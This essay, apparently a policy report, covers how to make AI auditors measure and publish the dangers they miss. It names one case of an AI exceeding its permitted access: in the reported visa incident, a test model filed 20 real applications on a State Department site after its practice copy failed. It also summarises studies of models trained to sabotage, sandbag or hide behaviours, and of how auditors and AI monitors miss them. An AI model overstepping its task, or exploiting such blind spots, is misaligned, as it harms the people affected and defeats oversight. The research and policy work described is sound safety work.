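Suppose, in the disclosure choice from the start, that the licence is worth 100 to an IVO, and that the IVO would lose it either by admitting a miss or by being exposed. Then A and E are both 100. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, the IVO loses 50 on average by staying silent and 100 by admitting the miss. Silence is better for the IVO whenever the chance of exposure is below 1. Silence would also break the seven-day rule, but the penalty for that is losing the same licence, so the rule adds no further loss. The bill's fines for breaking the audit rules apply to developers, not IVOs.

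Another provision of the bill partly corrects this. An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless its "willful misconduct" caused death or serious injury. It might therefore be sued for deliberate concealment but not for an honest mistake, which makes E larger than A. But victims would need clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct, and the IVO would hold much of that evidence.

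The Under Secretary would also have a reason to overlook an IVO's misses. The Under Secretary would license an IVO after finding its methods adequate, and would later decide whether it had failed. Carpenter saw the same conflict in the FDA office that both approved drugs and decided what to do when they proved harmful. The bill does not provide for anyone other than the Under Secretary to investigate. GAO would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, but would not have to count what they had missed.

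The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. This could work like the back-checks in Gujarat, except that those were random, and an IVO would face a second assessment only if an official asked for one. A company's staff might be the only people who could tell the official that something was wrong. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), listed whistleblower protections among its contents, but the FRONTIER Act has no section on them.

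### Audits and reporting laws in the states and Europe

Illinois was the first state to require audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

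Companies may struggle to find auditors even by then. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a newspaper column, argues that the law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Evaluators such as METR have some of the skills, but there are few of them, and most have never checked a company against a legal standard.

California has taken the opposite approach by setting standards for auditors without requiring any company to use one. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for IVOs. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires each IVO to report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not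 on how often it was wrong.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay describes the bill as having failed, but the legislature passed it without this protection. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not accept its conclusions.

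Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state may investigate the auditor and remove it from the register. The law also protects whistleblowers on the auditor's staff, who are the people most likely to know if the auditor missed something.

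AB 1405 became weaker as it went through the legislature. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans this only during the audit, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can therefore finish a favourable report and then apply for a job with the company. The investigations also concern misconduct, and an honest auditor that overlooked a serious danger may have broken no rule.

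Connecticut enacted a pilot in the spring of 2026 under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates will help companies defend themselves in court but won't fully protect them. The Institute for Law and AI expects developers to choose and pay these IVOs. Developers also have a reason to oppose any later correction to a certificate, because withdrawing it would help people who are suing them. Virginia has so far ordered only a study of IVO licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

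Other laws rely on companies to report on themselves. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets AI companies and the public report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither law requires audits. Somebody can still find out that an evaluator missed a danger by comparing an incident report with the evaluator's earlier findings.

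The European Union's AI Act also generally relies on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for independent evaluators to test signatories' riskiest models, but exempts a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

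If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would probably displace much of what the states have done, because the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in safety disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several, but the states would lose the power to impose stronger duties if the federal scheme proved too weak. California's protection for auditors' staff would probably survive, because it binds auditors and not developers.

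### Private regulators or insurers

The idea behind IVOs comes partly from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposes "regulatory markets". Under her proposal, the government would decide what level of safety it wants and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball supports a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation and backed SB 813.

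Supporters of private regulators argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private regulators would know the technology better and that competition would push them to improve their methods. The Institute for Law and AI objects that these regulators would be competing for the developers' business. In Gujarat, auditors' reports became far more accurate under a reform that stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

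Hadfield answers that the government can revoke the licence of a private regulator that does poor work. But if the worst accidents are rare, the government may have little evidence of poor work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year under a strict regulator and a 1% chance under a lax one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% under the strict regulator and 90% under the lax one. An official who at first thought a regulator equally likely to be strict or lax would, after ten years without a catastrophe, still put the chance that it was lax at 48%. The government would need to inspect the regulators' work directly instead of waiting for accidents.

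The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would assess the risks before selling a policy and would lose its own money if it underestimated them. An auditor paid by the developer may lose a client by reporting a danger, and loses little by missing one that never comes to light. An insurer has more reason to look for dangers, because it can charge more for the policy or refuse to sell it if it finds one.

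An insurer's incentive is limited by the amount it might have to pay. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Insurers would also have to set prices without a history of similar accidents, and some may not want to sell the cover. The January 2026 report *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

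Insurance would do less to make an overseer publish what it missed. Suppose an insurer discovers that a model it has covered for a year was more dangerous than it thought, and that people may already have been harmed. If it stays quiet, it might face a 10% chance of a $500 million claim, an expected cost of $50 million. If it publishes its findings, more victims would have the evidence to sue, and the chance might rise to 20%, which would raise the expected cost to $100 million. The insurer would do better to keep the findings private, make the developer fix the problem and raise the premium at renewal.

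The knowledge is also valuable to a competitor that is still charging too little for the same risk. Insurers might agree to share data on losses, since all of them would then set better prices, but they would have no reason to share it with the public. An insurer might expose a developer's lies to avoid paying a claim, but that would reveal the developer's misconduct, not necessarily the insurer's own miss. Mandatory insurance could therefore reduce misses while leaving the public no better informed about those that remain.

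### How much an audit can guarantee

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of private auditors with deep access to AI companies. Their report has 48 authors, including Ball and employees of METR, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Several work for organisations that might gain from such a system, and not every author endorses every claim.

The report distinguishes four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much auditors take on trust. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The report recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. It sets level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company instead of a single model. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived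 them about something important.

If companies labelled their audits this way, readers would know what a favourable report did not cover. Even if the company deceives no one, a level 1 audit can miss whatever the company has missed, as METR's March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 did. The FRONTIER Act's rules on access might allow audits close to level 2.

Financial auditing gives little reason to expect that auditors will catch deliberate fraud. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have their reputations at stake, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts despite the risk to its reputation. It also had established accounting rules to work from, which AI auditors lack.

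Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for auditors' independence than those in California's new laws. Auditors would disclose all financial ties and wait before moving to a company they had audited, and company staff would wait before becoming auditors. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

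It also proposes that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after a company changes its model. An auditor could then withdraw an outdated finding without admitting a mistake, which would make it easier to correct the record. But an auditor could also present a real mistake as a change in circumstances. To prevent this, auditors would have to publish their assumptions with the original finding so others could check whether anything had changed.

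Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also ask companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public studies of how good the audits are. These studies would matter even with the new body, because an inspector of auditors can report a sharp improvement without explaining it, as the PCAOB recently did.

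## Making AI overseers measure and publish what they miss

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor California's new laws would make an auditor publish how often it misses a danger. Few auditors could give such a figure today, because nobody knows how many dangers they had the chance to find. An overseer can estimate its miss rate by searching for planted faults, or by comparing its findings with those of another auditor of the same system. Learning why a particular danger got through requires a post-mortem that covers what the overseer knew and did.

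### Searching for planted faults

In a planted-fault test of an AI auditor, testers hide flaws in AI models and check whether the auditor finds them, much as airport checkpoints are tested with fake bombs. The testers usually include some harmless models too, so they can count false alarms as well as misses.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its models before release. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two harmless models. An automated agent tested the models in about 700 situations, and then a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the models.

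*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, set at the UK AI Security Institute. A model sandbags if it hides an ability during a test, which can make a dangerous model look safe. One team trained two models to sandbag and gave three harmless models odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

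Two larger tests followed in 2026. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors could find faults hidden in research records. One researcher produced 10 honest records of AI safety experiments and 12 sabotaged ones, which contained 33 faults. Each of 25 auditors had 90 minutes per record and could use AI assistants.

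| Test | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with automated agent | 3 of 3 saboteurs | 0 of 2 harmless models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 sandbagging models | 3 of 3 harmless models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, investigator with ordinary chat | Right behaviour in 35.5% of runs | The test had no harmless models |
| Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors | 17% of chances to identify a fault fully | 31% of audits of honest records, at a level of suspicion that caught 51% of audits of sabotaged ones |

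Anthropic's audit needed the human because the agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although the agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts. In the sandbagging test, the auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, then another 80 hours with permission to train the models. They classified two of the five models correctly, fewer than coin tosses would get on average.

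Better tools and stronger models help. The best tool in AuditBench raised the success rate to 58%. In the test of research records, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults on average, well above the human figure. But 13 of the 33 faults were never fully identified by any person or AI model.

A published score should come with its margin of error, because most of these tests are small. An auditor that finds 14 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate of 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 60% to 78%. By the same calculation, Anthropic's score of three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 44%. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because they had so few models and only one team of auditors.

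### Why a planted fault may be easier to find

Auditors in a test know that somebody has probably hidden a flaw, so they keep looking. Planted flaws may also be easier to find, because planters usually add them by briefly training the model further on a narrow subject, which can leave clear traces inside it. A flaw that develops during normal training may be more diffuse.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a habit in a model affects how easily tools can find it. They gave small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internal workings still did much better on some versions than on others.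 The tools often had more trouble finding the habit when the researchers worked it into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise.

AuditBench shows a similar spread. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. An auditor could therefore more than double its published score by planting flaws with the training method that makes them easiest to find.

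Some planted faults may be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their models directly to sandbag, and that if a model learned to sandbag by accident, its visible reasoning might reveal this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also leaves open whether results on implanted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Publishing a score honestly means saying what kinds of fault the auditor faced and how they were made.

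Testers can also miss behaviour because it is rare. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the sizes of eight sets of safety tests with the sizes needed, and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A good score on frequent flaws is little evidence about such harms, so planters should include some flaws that appear only in unusual circumstances.

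Past incidents can supply more realistic test cases. Once somebody has confirmed that a model misbehaved, other auditors can examine the original records without knowing the outcome. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which AI auditors from three model families all caught five known cases of cheating. But somebody had already caught those five, so they may have been easier to detect than cases nobody has noticed.

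### How auditors could game a published miss rate

An auditor that flagged every model would have a miss rate of zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) that auditors report their false alarms beside their detections to make this tactic visible. Some AI auditors raise many false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined an ordinary model with no planted quirk and correctly concluded only about half the time that it had none.

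False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if one research project in 100 were sabotaged and auditors performed as they did in the test, only about 1.6% of the audits that raised an alarm would involve real sabotage. Staff who kept receiving such alarms would soon start to ignore them.

Auditors could also prepare for the test without getting better at finding flaws in other models. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models so that other researchers could use them, but auditors can now practise on the flaws in those models. A licensing body would therefore need to plant new flaws for each round. It could publish the old ones afterwards so that outsiders could check whether the round had been too easy. Neither the auditor nor a developer that employs it should choose the flaws.

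Publishing miss rates would also require a different licensing rule from the FRONTIER Act's, under which an IVO can lose its licence for a single miss. An auditor that finds 70% of serious faults has less than a 3% chance of finding all of the next ten. If every miss led to revocation, nearly every auditor would in time lose its licence or learn to hide its misses. The government could instead revoke a licence for concealment or for a detection rate well below that of other auditors, so that an auditor would risk much less by admitting one miss.

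### Comparing two auditors' lists

Nobody has a complete list of a real system's faults, but two auditors who search the same system separately can estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after a software inspection, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts.

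Suppose one auditor finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. The second auditor found six of the first auditor's 12, so she seems to catch about half of all faults. If her ten faults are half of the total, the total is 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6) out of an estimated 20, so about four remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, gives a total of 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

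The auditors must each search the whole system and write down their findings before they talk to each other. If they divide the work, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. False alarms also inflate it. If three of the first auditor's 12 faults were not real, the estimate should be 9 × 10 ÷ 6, or 15. Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same fault, which is harder for an AI system's behaviour than for smokestack readings like those in the Gujarat back-checks.

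The same method might reveal gaps in the records auditors depend on. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from logs. That work has so far used only synthetic data.

### When auditors miss the same faults

Overlap estimates are too low when auditors share a blind spot. In one of the sabotaged research records, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major fault, and none fully identified any other. Any two of those four would have produced an estimate of one fault (1 × 1 ÷ 1), although the record contained six.

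A formula shows how much a shared blind spot matters. Let pA and pB be the two auditors' miss rates. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one auditor's miss says nothing about the other's. For two equally good auditors, it is 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

If both miss rates are 0.2 and ρ is 0, the share of faults that both auditors miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The overlap estimate can fail badly under these conditions, as the example of a system with 100 faults shows.

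| | Misses unrelated (ρ = 0) | Misses related (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults each auditor finds | 80 | 80 |
| Faults on both lists | 64 | 72 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 89 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 4 | 1 |
| True number that both missed | 4 | 12 |

When the two auditors tend to miss the same faults, their lists agree more and so look more reassuring, even though the auditors have missed three times as many faults. An overlap estimate that excludes false alarms is therefore best read as a minimum.

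Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this formula to an AI system and the AI auditor that checks it. If both run on the same underlying model, an input that misleads the system will probably mislead the auditor too. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps very little. By their calculation, n equally correlated auditors are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. Using several companies' models may not solve the problem either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones.

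They also use their model to compare audit arrangements. An outside firm using the audited company's own AI model did much worse than an in-house team with different models and records that nobody could secretly alter. The comparison uses assumed inputs rather than measured ones, and they warn readers not to treat the percentages as real detection rates. The argument behind it is still sound, because a financially independent auditor can have the same blind spots as the system it audits.

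*Automating ML for Science* tested whether a Claude auditor might be lenient towards Claude agents by having Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models audit the same 40 runs. The three auditors agreed on every run and found no cheating. This is some evidence against favouritism, but they would also have agreed if all three had missed the same cheating.

Using both people and AI models as auditors seems sensible. In the test of research records, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two faults that no person had even partly identified, and people fully identified one fault that every AI auditor had missed. An audit report could also name the models the auditor used, so readers could judge whether a second audit was likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

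### A post-mortem on the overseer

Miss rates measure only an auditor's average performance. If its rules covered five points, a required post-mortem could show why the auditor cleared a particular model that later did harm, and whether anyone there had doubts.

| Point | A workable rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident involving a model the overseer had cleared, or the withdrawal of an earlier finding; also a few cleared models each year, picked at random | The overseer decides that nothing went wrong, or the law counts only financial losses and so misses a case like Washington Mutual |
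| Author | A body that did not hire, license or advise the overseer | Officials judge their own earlier decision |
| Deadline | Basic facts within 30 days and a full report within six months | Developers have replaced the model before anyone learns from the failure |
| Publication | A public version on the day officials get the full one, with a reason for each cut | The overseer negotiates the wording or waits for attention to fade |
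| Duty to reply | A public answer to each recommendation within 90 days, as the transport department owes the NTSB | The overseer ignores the report |

Random selection is the most unusual of these rules. It would let investigators examine misses that have not yet caused an incident and compare failures with ordinary work.

The other triggers depend on someone reporting incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported to the American government. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

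In October the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. That process could trigger post-mortems if somebody matched each incident with every earlier evaluation of the same model. In the visa case, an investigator could ask who had tested the model before May and whether they had ever given it a broken practice website.

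### Who might investigate

American lawmakers from both parties have proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, November 2026). Chatzipanagiotis has proposed independent investigation authorities under the EU's AI Act, modelled on those in aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports that idea and argues that the company, the regulator and the investigator should be three separate bodies, because otherwise companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

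Other proposals would leave more of the work with one agency. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency would contain the incident and then strengthen defences against future ones. This could be fast, but if the same agency had tested the model before release, it would have a reason to leave that test out of its account of the incident.

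*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls on Congress to set up a temporary bipartisan commission modeled on the 9/11 Commission. A temporary commission can examine the whole oversight system, including Congress's role, but it cannot write a post-mortem on every later failure.

An investigation board would help uncover hidden misses only if it could investigate evaluators, auditors and government testers as well as developers, and demand their working papers. With only the developer's files, the board would learn what the model did but perhaps very little about what the auditor missed.

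An inspector general for AI could be a smaller first step than an investigation board. The Commerce Department already has an inspector general, who can examine CAISI's work without a new law and could examine the Under Secretary's licensing decisions if the FRONTIER Act passed. An office whose staff understood AI would do this better. It would have no direct authority over private auditors, though, so Congress would have to give it access to their files or leave the auditors to an investigation board.

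Either body would face political pressure. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes a five-member AI regulator and sees a good argument for making it independent of the president, but he thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress can do so. He suggests that a president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce that promise, and the dismissals of January 2025 show that a president might ignore even a legal duty to give notice.

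Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing bodies to a regulator under White House control. Formally private status offers such bodies limited protection, since the PCAOB has that status and the SEC has still removed most of its board. GAO may be better placed to conduct post-mortems because it answers to Congress. Congress can also apply pressure, but getting its two parties to agree to suppress a report would be harder than getting a single official to do it.

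### Protecting staff who disagree

A post-mortem can show what the overseer knew only if its staff wrote down their doubts. They will do so more readily if they cannot be fired for dissenting. California's AB 1405 gives an auditor's staff some such protection, but the FRONTIER Act does not. Chatzipanagiotis proposes separating incident reports from legal liability, as aviation does, so that people's reports of their mistakes cannot be used against them.

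Legal protection may not be enough. Nobody used the FDA's procedure for dissenting scientists in its first 15 months, perhaps because staff did not see it as independent. An AI auditor could avoid that problem by letting any reviewer add a dated dissent to the file without permission. A copy would go to an outside body, which would open it only if a post-mortem began. The auditor's managers could not remove the dissent, and the reviewer would not have to accuse anyone in public.

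Staff might then register a doubt about every model to protect themselves. One remedy is to have each reviewer record the probability that the auditor's conclusion is wrong. The record would show if someone wrote 50% every time, which would give investigators no useful information. If a reviewer wrote 2% for most models and 40% for the one that later caused harm, the higher estimate would be important evidence.

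### Hindsight, secrets and the shortage of experts

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by giving several experts who do not know what happened the overseer's original file, mixed in with files on models that caused no trouble. If eight of ten experts also clear the model, the overseer probably made a reasonable judgment with the tests it had, and the remedy is better tests. If only two clear it, the overseer's judgment is harder to defend. This works best soon after an incident, before the experts have read about it in the news.

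Investigators will sometimes be unable to find the cause of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Air crash investigators, by contrast, have decades of earlier crashes to draw on and an agreed understanding of how aircraft fail. An AI post-mortem should therefore be allowed to conclude that nobody knows why the model behaved as it did, but it should still establish what the overseer tested and what it left out.

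Security is a legitimate reason to withhold a detailed list of the flaws auditors miss, since the list would help anyone who wanted to hide one. As with the airport tests, it is a weaker reason to withhold the overall miss rate. An overseer that leaves something out can follow METR's practice of telling readers whether the omitted material was important to its conclusions. Someone other than the overseer should check that statement, because a redaction can also hide an embarrassing mistake.

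All this work needs people who understand frontier AI and do not depend on the companies that build it. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that almost no AI auditors are both appointed and paid by a third party. Baird wants to embed independent reviewers in AI companies, where they would learn a great deal but might grow close to the people they review. An investigation board could follow the NTSB and let company experts explain the technology without letting them vote on the cause. Blind reviews would also allow more of the few available experts to take part, since a reviewer who does not know which company or auditor is involved has less opportunity to favour a friend.

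AI models could do part of a board's investigation, and the best already find more planted faults than people do. But the strongest models come from the developers being audited. A board that used Claude to investigate an audit of Claude would risk missing what the audit missed, so it would also need a model from at least one other company and a person to read the evidence.
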